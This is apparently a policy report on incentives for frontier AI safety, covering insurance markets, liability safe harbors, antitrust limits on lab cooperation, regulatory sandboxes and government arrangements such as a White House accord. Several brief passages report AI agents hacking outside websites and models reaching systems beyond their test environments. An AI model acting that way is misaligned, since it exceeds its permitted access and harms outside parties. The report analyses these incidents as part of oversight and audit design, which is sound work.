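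The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the safety assessments of the federal regulator and the industry's own safety institute. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of operating one reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Premiums also include a margin for profit and caution, so the insurers may have been less pessimistic than the study implies, but they did not underprice the risk.

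The government's part of the scheme gave weaker incentives for safety. The government charged operators a fixed fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid the same as a careless one with a plant of the same size. Weil argues that the cap on liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

The nuclear record shows that a specialised insurer can judge a rare risk well. A strict federal regulator was inspecting the reactors too, so we can't tell how much safer insurance made them. Unlike frontier AI, reactors also change slowly and fail in ways that engineers understand.

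Cyber insurance is a better guide to a fast-changing technology. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses. Yet insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's cyber premiums in claims. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to normal.

These figures show that insurers can price cyber risk across the whole market, partly because their policies exclude many catastrophes. They don't show that insurance made customers more secure. Trout cites work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers struggle to price the risk of individual companies. They also found that insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about security failures hidden. This reduces liability but makes it harder to learn from a breach.

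### What can AI companies buy in 2026?

A small market for AI insurance has developed. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the combinations. They claimed to cover the threat in 53 percent of these, excluded it in 20 percent and were unclear in the rest. The 53 percent figure probably overstates real cover, because it relies largely on marketing material rather than policy wording.

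| Insurer | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Backing for a seller's promise that its AI will perform as stated, since 2018 |
| Armilla | AI liability cover, with a limit of $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | Cover of up to $50 million for failures of AI agents, tied to an audit called AIUC-1 |
| Coalition | Help in responding to deepfakes, and AI cover within cyber policies |

AIUC comes closest to making safety a condition of cover. The market has no common audit, although insurers that cover employment claims increasingly want documented checks for bias.

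Insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading and most business customers had not checked their cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims.

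Some exclusions may simply reflect a lack of data. A harder problem is that thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally count on only a few customers having losses in any given year. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this kind of loss across many customers.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls on the US government to help build a stronger insurance market for AI, because businesses may avoid AI that they can't insure. This would mainly benefit businesses that use AI. It could reward safer developers indirectly if insurers charged lower premiums to businesses that chose safer models.

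Frontier developers face much larger losses than these products cover. AIUC's policy covers at most $50 million, one-fortieth of the minimum that Trout proposes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

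## Should safe conduct protect a company from lawsuits?

Some lawmakers would protect developers from lawsuits in return for safer conduct. Under such a safe harbor, a company does something the state wants, such as publishing its test results or hiring an outside inspector, and the people it injures lose some of their power to sue. This makes the company's legal position more predictable, but it benefits the public only if the conduct prevents more harm than the fear of lawsuits would have.

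### One patient's claim

Suppose a doctor uses an AI tool to check a dose of medicine. The tool misplaces a decimal point, the doctor trusts it, and the patient suffers $2 million of harm. The developer had seen the same error several times in its own tests but released the tool anyway. An approved inspector had given the tool a safety certificate.

Without a safe harbor, the patient can sue the developer for negligence. The patient has to prove that a careful developer would have fixed the error, and the test records are good evidence of that. The developer can point to its certificate as evidence of care, and the jury weighs the certificate against the test records.

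If the law gives certified developers full immunity, the judge dismisses the claim, perhaps before the patient's lawyers ever see the test records.

An affirmative defence lets the developer win even if everything the patient alleges is true, but the developer has to prove that the defence applies. Its strength depends on its conditions. If the developer only has to show that the tool had a certificate on the day of the injury, the defence is almost as strong as immunity. If the developer also has to show that it looked for faults and corrected them, the ignored test results would probably defeat the defence.

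Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the developer was careful until the patient produces evidence that it was not. The test records would probably be enough to rebut the presumption. Since a patient who alleges negligence has to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption changes little unless the law demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it. Under strict liability it would change nothing, because the developer would be liable however careful it had been.

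These differences affect how much developers spend on safety. In the first section's example, the developer would adopt the $10 million safety measure if it expected to pay more than about 30 percent of outsiders' losses. If a presumption defeated half of all valid claims, the developer would pay 50 percent and would still adopt the measure. With full immunity it would pay nothing, so it would adopt the measure only if the certificate required it.

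### What do actual laws offer?

| Law | Who gets protection | From which claims | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Developers | Claims over errors made while a licensed professional uses the AI for a client | Publish and update detailed documents about the model | In committee in June 2026 |
| California's SB 813, early versions | At first anyone sued over a certified system, later only its developer | Personal injury and property damage | A certificate from a private body | Dropped before the bill passed |
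| California's SB 813, as signed | Nobody automatically | None, though an audit counts as evidence in claims of harm from AI | An audit that follows a standard identified under the law | Signed in September 2026 |
| Texas's AI law | Developers and businesses that use AI | Penalties sought by the state attorney general | Discover the violation in one of the listed ways, or correct it within 60 days of notice | In force since January 2026 |
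| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers | Discrimination claims over decisions that AI influenced | The customer used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor promoted | Starts in January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |

The first of these comes closest to full immunity. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would require a developer to publish a model card describing the model's training data, tests, intended uses and limits, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including those users normally can't see. The developer could leave out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each omission in writing. It would also have to give doctors and other professionals a clear account of the tool's known failures.

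If the developer had disclosed the decimal error, the patient could still sue the doctor but would probably lose the claim against the developer. The patient's best argument would be that releasing the tool with a known dosing fault was reckless, since the immunity doesn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. If the developer had left the error out of its documents, it would not qualify for immunity. A developer that finds a serious new fault has 30 days to update its documents, and loses its immunity if missing that deadline causes harm.

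Senator Cynthia Lummis wrote that the bill "doesn’t create blanket immunity for AI", according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). That is accurate, but the bill does not limit the immunity to claims by the professional's clients. If an engineer used AI to design a bridge for a city and the bridge fell on a passer-by, the AI's developer could be immune from the passer-by's claim too. The bill was meant to take effect in December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in committee in June 2026.

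The first version of California's SB 813 was similarly generous. It gave an affirmative defence to anyone sued over a certified AI system, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". In one of its examples, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian, whose family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

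State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption for developers alone. Later versions dropped the presumption too, as the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Courts could probably have considered an audit without the new law. An audit can also help the injured person. The patient's case would be stronger if an audit had found the decimal error and the developer had ignored it.

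Texas law protects companies only against enforcement by the state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025) bans several uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, so the patient's ordinary negligence claim would still go ahead. The law presumes that companies took reasonable care, but this adds little protection because most of the bans apply only to intentional conduct.

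A company is also not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, outside feedback or certain internal reviews. The law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats compliance with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework for generative AI as a separate defence. The statute's clause is narrower, protecting a company that discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the NIST framework or a similar one. On that reading, a company that follows the framework but never discovers its violation gets no protection from the clause.

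Colorado has abandoned the two defences in its earlier AI law. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and presumed they had done so if they made certain disclosures and assessments. It also gave an affirmative defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and took steps to find and correct violations. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before these duties began.

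Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers AI that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Compliance is explicitly no defence. But a developer is not liable for discrimination under the new rules if a customer uses its product for something it did not intend, document or advertise. For example, the developer of a tool for sorting job applications would not be liable if a landlord used it to reject tenants. This gives developers a reason to state clearly what their products are for. The new law may start late because of a legal challenge by xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

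### Is the bargain worth it?

Supporters of safe harbors want developers to know in advance what the law requires. Under negligence law, a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable care until a jury decides. According to the RISE Act's preamble, this uncertainty has slowed the use of AI in professions such as medicine and law.

Protection from lawsuits can also encourage developers to be honest. A list of a tool's known failures helps doctors, but it also helps injured patients' lawyers, so the developer has a reason to keep it short. Cyber insurers' lawyers similarly keep security failures hidden. The RISE Act would make disclosure a condition of protection.

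Another argument is that private experts can revise safety standards faster than a legislature can. A group of academics and civil society experts made this argument for SB 813. It is a good reason to use outside experts but a weaker reason to limit lawsuits, since courts can consider an expert standard without treating it as conclusive.

The main objection to this protection is that nobody knows enough about AI to decide what companies should have to do to earn it. Weil and Arnold (2025) call safe harbors risky because both the size of the dangers and the value of the safeguards are uncertain. Their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, were published by the Institute for Law & AI but do not represent its views. If the state protects developers that follow a list of precautions, they have much less reason to look for better ones. Weil and Arnold add that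 it would be historically unusual to give up legal claims in return for measures as light as transparency and outside checks. They also expect insurance to stop tracking risk if companies no longer have to pay for the harm they cause.

This objection is convincing for catastrophic risks, where the list of precautions is most likely to be incomplete, but less so for everyday professional tools. Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified where injuries are common despite good care, as in healthcare, because many people would sue the wrong party. A doctor who remains liable also has a reason to pay more for a safer tool. But each doctor sees only a few of a tool's errors, while the developer can collect reports of all of them and fix the fault once. The developer is therefore best placed to prevent further injuries, and immunity would weaken its incentive to do so.

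The Texas approach has a smaller downside because injured people keep their ordinary claims, while relief from state penalties gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. However, the clause on self-discovered violations does not expressly require the company to fix what it finds.

### Who checks the verifiers?

A safe harbor that depends on a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. SB 813 lets developers hire independent verification organizations to issue these certificates, but doesn't require them to. To gain this status, an auditor must describe its staff, tests and methods to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency has until 2028 to write the criteria, which must cover technical skill and independence from the companies being assessed. It must also set procedures for removing verifiers. These procedures must consider false statements,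 conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

Developers choose and pay the verifiers, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. If a strict verifier rejects a model, the developer can take it to a more lenient verifier, and the strict one loses business.

Legal protection makes this problem worse. If a developer expects $100 million in claims and a certificate would block them all, finding a verifier that will approve the model is worth up to $100 million to the developer. SB 813 as signed reduces this temptation by making an audit worth much less in court, but it also gives developers less reason to seek one.

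The law bans fees that depend on the result of an assessment, which stops a developer from openly paying for approval, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. Verifiers must report annually on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence, so outsiders may notice falling standards, although verifiers can remove trade secrets and security details from these reports.

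A stronger remedy is to weaken the financial link between verifiers and developers. In a June 2026 proposal quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding and wanted evaluators to publish their disagreements with a developer's own risk report. A state could go further by assigning verifiers itself, repeating a sample of their audits, and making verifiers pay for harm caused by careless approvals.

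These remedies work better when there are enough qualified verifiers, since a regulator may hesitate to remove one it can't replace. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a verifier, estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise. Industry groups opposing a related bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

A government can also require audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that the Illinois legislature had passed a bill requiring annual audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A mandate ensures demand for verifiers, but the conflict of interest remains if developers still choose their own verifiers.

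### Can rivals legally agree to be careful?

Developers may also want legal protection for working together on safety. According to the race models, rivals would all benefit from an agreement to take more care. But agreements between rivals are suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition.

US courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that AI labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust action may deter them.

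A developer runs the least legal risk by acting alone. It can normally delay its own model for as long as it likes, provided it has not agreed the delay with a rival. Sharing a method for detecting misuse, testing each other's released models or writing a voluntary standard open to everyone also carries fairly little legal risk. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, lists standards and safety testing among the kinds of cooperation that often help competition.

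Joint tests of unreleased models are less certain to be legal, because they can reveal what a rival plans to sell and when. An agreement to delay releases or cap the size of training runs is the most legally doubtful, since it limits what the companies produce. Even a safety purpose may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would endanger the public. An American court could therefore see a cartel in the kind of agreement modeled by Han and colleagues in 2021, in which developers promise to work safely and punish a rival that cheats. If Congress ordered the same delay, the companies would be obeying a law and would need no agreement with each other.

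Uncertainty about antitrust law can be enough to discourage cooperation. Lawfare argues that cautious companies may avoid a joint project because they think regulators might object. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that this harm is hard to see because it consists mostly of projects that never happen. It points to a 2025 safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. The companies may have set that limit because of antitrust worries, or simply to protect commercial secrets.

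Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. The 2025 evaluation supports Altman on testing, but Amodei has the better argument if the talks are about slowing down together.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Similar opinions do not amount to an agreement, so the subscribers will need evidence that the companies coordinated. But successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim is worrying. If an illegal agreement cost 50 million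 subscribers $1 a month for a year, the companies could owe them $1.8 billion.

In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on new guidance for cooperation between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* page describes a panel on whether existing law allows companies to cooperate on AI safety or whether they need clearer guidance. Most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

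Their caution is reasonable, because developers could use a broad exemption to keep prices high by delaying cheaper models and calling the delay a safety measure. But guidance only indicates when the agencies are likely to sue. It does not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers, so a company that follows it can still face an expensive case. Congress could pass a law blocking such claims, and Lawfare suggests modeling it on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover test results and warnings about dangerous faults, but exclude prices and release dates.

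## Do regulatory sandboxes serve both innovation and safety?

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes relief from the rules. The regulator sees how each product works before it goes on general sale. The idea comes from drug trials, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) credits it to Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser. The first sandbox opened in 2016, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting selected financial technology (fintech) firms test products.

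### One product's path through a sandbox

Suppose a start-up in the European Union wants to sell the dose-checking tool from the previous section there. It applies to a national authority to join a regulatory sandbox, and the authority judges whether the tool is innovative and close enough to finished. In the first call for Spain's pilot sandbox, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20 percent of the score. Ahern doubts that regulators have the skills to judge this.

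The firm and the authority then agree on a test plan. Draft EU rules require the plan to cover objectives, timing, methods and safeguards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). In this case, the tool might check 500 prescriptions alongside a pharmacist, who catches any mistake before it reaches a patient. If the tool misplaces a decimal point, the firm has to deal with the fault. The authority can suspend the test if no measure reduces the risk enough.

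Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and their results. Under the EU AI Act's Article 57, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, it must also publish a yearly report on its sandbox, including incidents and lessons. The European Commission can use the yearly report when it revises the rules, so one firm's decimal error could lead to better guidance for everyone. The exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, so competitors may never learn the details.

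### Guidance or exemption?

Some sandboxes help firms follow the rules, while others suspend the rules. The AI Act's sandboxes mostly give guidance. A firm that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's advice in good faith cannot be fined for breaking the Act. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, helped supervise the test and gave advice, that regulator cannot fine the firm under its own law either. But the laws still apply, and anyone the test injures can sue.

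Ahern argues that exemptions make more sense while officials are still designing rules for a new technology, because they can see what happens without the old rules. The EU has already written its AI rules, and firms mainly need help applying them. Guidance also leaves the public with more protection than an exemption would.

The protection from fines is worth little at first, because firms have few high-risk duties to break until the main ones begin. The law firm Cooley explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for systems such as job-screening software, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

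A sandbox also does not certify that a product complies with the law. Before selling a high-risk system, a firm must complete a conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the firm either does the assessment itself or pays an independent organisation, called a notified body, to do it. The sandbox authority cannot replace either check, but its exit report counts in the firm's favour and should speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

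Some scholars want the law to presume that a system complies once it successfully exits a sandbox, which would save firms from proving compliance twice. But a short test can miss rare faults. If the dose-checking tool makes a dangerous error once in 2,000 prescriptions, a test of 500 prescriptions has a 78 percent chance of missing it. A certificate based on that test would give doctors false confidence.

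Without a certificate, though, firms have less reason to take part. They can get the presumption by following official technical standards, once those exist. They may also hesitate to show trade secrets and weaknesses to an authority that can stop their tests. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms with good lawyers may skip the sandbox. Start-ups have more to gain from free advice.

### Europe's slow start

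The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed to the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review.

That count depends on the definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also lists Denmark's sandbox as operational, but Ahern treats it as a data protection sandbox and found no detailed public plan for a Danish sandbox under the AI Act. Finland expected to have its sandbox rules in force by February 2026, but in June its government had yet to put the bill before parliament, according to Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026).

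Spain ran Europe's first AI sandbox. It chose 12 of 44 applications, including a tool for checking job candidates and a telephone system for monitoring patients. Testing began in April 2025, and 11 systems had finished by the closing ceremony on 12 June 2026, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The pilot also produced public guides to the AI Act, which can help firms that didn't take part. The ministry announced no figures on faults found or time saved, so the pilot's effect on safety and innovation is unclear. The ministry plans new calls for applicants.

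The pilot took 14 months, but a state that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give firms only four months in it before the duties for job-screening software begin.

Supervising a sandbox also takes many staff with expertise in the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and the authority has to involve other regulators. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that firms may choose the least strict sandbox. States can share a sandbox, which would help small countries, but Ahern found no sign in mid-2025 that any planned to.

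Common rules would reduce the differences between countries, but the Commission's version was still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on it (EDPS, 2026). *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that member states had agreed on broader principles for sandboxes in any industry, which allow temporary exemptions from some rules. The Commission had proposed these principles as a non-binding recommendation (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*), so they do not add exemptions to the AI Act.

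### American and British alternatives

Programmes in the United States and the United Kingdom put more emphasis on relief from existing rules.

| Programme | What a firm can get | Main limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Advice, an exit report and protection from fines | The law still applies | States must have a sandbox by August 2027 |
| Utah's AI Learning Laboratory | Lower fines, time to correct violations, or relief from some state rules | The state negotiates each agreement, for a limited time | Created in 2024 |
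| Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act | Exemption from federal rules for two years, renewable up to a total of ten | The firm must explain the risks and how it will reduce them | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
| UK's AI Growth Lab | Temporary changes to rules that hold back AI | Protections such as consumer rights and safety rules stay in force | Proposed in October 2025, with comments invited until January 2026 |

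Utah has the most practical experience of the three. One of its first agreements was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. The state's work on such apps contributed to a 2025 law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data. The law is a good example of a regulator learning from a sandbox, but it does not show that the app was safe.

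In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Patients gain from the exemption if the old requirement for a doctor's approval mostly caused delays, but it puts them at risk if doctors often caught dangerous errors.

The SANDBOX Act would give the White House more power. The agency responsible for a rule would review each request for an exemption, but the head of the White House science office could overrule a refusal. That could help a firm facing an overcautious agency, but it could also let political officials set aside a safety rule against the advice of the people who understand it best.

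### What happened in finance

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from the UK's fintech programme. In a 2024 article in the Review of Finance, Giulio Cornelli and co-authors measured how much capital firms raised before and after they entered. The regulator admitted firms in groups, so the researchers could compare early entrants with later ones. The regulator had chosen both, whereas a simple comparison with other firms might only show that it picked promising ones. The researchers also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

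Entering the sandbox increased the amount of capital firms raised by about 15 percent and their probability of raising any by about 50 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors knowing more about the firms. Participants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

The Future of Life Institute gives a much larger figure, reporting that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. This gap probably reflects which firms succeed in a sandbox more than what the sandbox does for them. The 15 percent estimate is more credible, although firms that applied early may already have been closer to raising money.

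Neither figure measures safety. Investors may have been drawn by the firms' clearer path to market, and harm to customers could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Critics worry about "riskwashing", in which a regulator's involvement makes a product look safer than it is. Firms in the sandbox may also have drawn capital away from firms outside it. Ahern cites a World Bank review in which policymakers reported mixed effects on competition. The review also noted that advice services are cheaper than sandboxes and can help far more firms.

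### Who pays if a test injures someone?

Suppose the pharmacist also misses the decimal error, and a patient suffers €2 million of harm. If the start-up followed its plan, the authority cannot fine it under the AI Act, but the start-up can still owe the patient compensation. If the start-up has only €500,000, the patient may not receive most of the money.

Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, proposes that the state compensate people injured in AI sandboxes without requiring them to prove fault, because the state helped design the test and so shares responsibility for the risk. Tran also argues that exemptions make negligence harder to prove, because a firm can say it followed the regulator's rules. This argument is stronger for Utah than for the EU, where firms' legal duties stay in place. Utah's programme disclaims state liability for losses from participation.

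Tran's proposal is modeled on vaccine injury compensation. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove American companies to stop making the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and by 1984 only one company still made it. In 1986, Congress created a no-fault scheme to compensate injured people and keep vaccines available. Tran hopes a similar scheme would encourage small firms to test AI and give regulators injury data they could use to make later tests safer.

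A no-fault scheme still requires determining whether the AI caused the injury, which can be difficult with a system that nobody fully understands. It also suits harm to one person, such as an overdose, better than disinformation or discrimination spread across thousands of people. Tran acknowledges that the case is mainly theoretical and that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI.

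The main danger is moral hazard, since taxpayers would cover firms' mistakes. The American vaccine scheme is funded by a tax on each dose instead of by general taxpayers, and an AI sandbox could similarly charge its participants. If 50 firms each had a 1 percent chance of causing €2 million of harm, the expected cost would be €1 million, or €20,000 per firm. But a flat charge would not reward careful firms, so the scheme should charge more for riskier tests or make firms pay part of each claim. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance instead, which could also reward care if insurers can judge the risk of a new product.

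### Do sandboxes suit frontier models?

Sandboxes suit products built on frontier models better than they suit the models themselves. The dose-checking test limits the danger by limiting the number of prescriptions. Limiting the number of users doesn't work for an AI agent that can break into other computers, because it can harm people outside the test. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into outside websites. A sandbox for such a system would need strong technical barriers even if it had few users.

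Timing is another problem. Ahern notes that the OECD recommends sandboxes mainly for products nearly ready for market. A frontier model can be dangerous before that stage, if someone steals it or the developer's staff give it access to important systems. The AI Act allows sandboxes to cover training, but a 14-month programme like Spain's would be too slow for developers that release several models a year.

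The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, open an EU-wide sandbox. The sandbox covers products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it could admit a frontier developer's chatbot. But the AI Office would supervise the product rather than the model, and smaller companies would have priority.

A hospital tool built on a frontier model is better suited to a sandbox. Its makers can test it on a limited number of cases, doctors can check the answers, and a regulator can learn from ordinary mistakes. If a mistake comes from the underlying model, the makers can report it to the model's developer, which can then fix it for every product that uses the model.

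## What do governments now ask of frontier developers, and what do they offer in return?

Governments deal with frontier developers mostly through voluntary pledges, reporting laws and conditions for putting a model on the market, rather than through sandboxes. The table compares four arrangements in effect in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What developers have to do | What they receive | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
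|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No specified benefit | Auditors the company hires | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents | No direct benefit | The state, mostly from the company's own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | An accepted way to prove compliance, for those that sign the Code | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
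| China's registration rules | Test and register a service before offering it to the public | Access to the Chinese market | The internet regulator | A warning or suspension of the service |

Only the European and Chinese arrangements give developers something that depends on their conduct.

### Six companies' promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should have when they train and deploy frontier models.

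If an AI agent breaks into an outside company's website during a test, the developer's internal controls should detect the break-in. An internal team should confirm that the alarm worked and that engineers fixed the fault. An outside auditor should assess whether the controls work in general. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company deals with the problems. This scenario is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

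The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

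The accord sets no date for the audits themselves, so a company could meet every deadline before an outsider has examined any of its models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord names no consequences for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

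In the 2021 race model by Han and colleagues, weak sanctions led some developers to sign an agreement and then cheat. The accord may invite the same cheating, because it has no sanctions and private audits would make cheating hard for rivals to notice. It could still improve safety at a company whose board wants to know about problems and has not been hearing about them.

### What did the administration offer?

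When Trump announced the accord, he also repeated his support for new data centres, which the companies need and many communities oppose. TechSpot reports that he promised "massive contributions to communities" from the companies and said the only reason to oppose data centres was wanting to end up "backwards and poor".

This support is valuable, but it does not reward safety, because a company that ignores the accord keeps it too. Trump had already ordered faster federal permits for large data centres in July 2025, more than a year before the accord. The government could make permits an incentive by reserving the fastest ones for companies that had completed an audit. If opening a data centre three months early added $100 million in profit, that would far exceed the $6 million needed to change the developer's decision in the first section's example.

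The companies may also gain public trust, which Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said was the accord's purpose. They may hope the accord will make Congress less likely to pass a law, although according to its text, writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The administration can also influence developers by reviewing models before release. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing such models on a voluntary basis, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. In a voluntary review, the developer gives officials access to the model, the officials test it for dangerous abilities, and the developer decides what to do about the results.

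In practice the developer may have less choice. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had such advanced hacking abilities that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which implies that a developer already needs something close to permission.

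Permission is a powerful incentive because a developer that loses it can't sell its model. But export law is meant to control what goes abroad and sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so developers can't tell in advance which precautions will satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War gives some reason to fear that officials might treat companies differently.

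### Three states with frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by passing laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three states' laws as built on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

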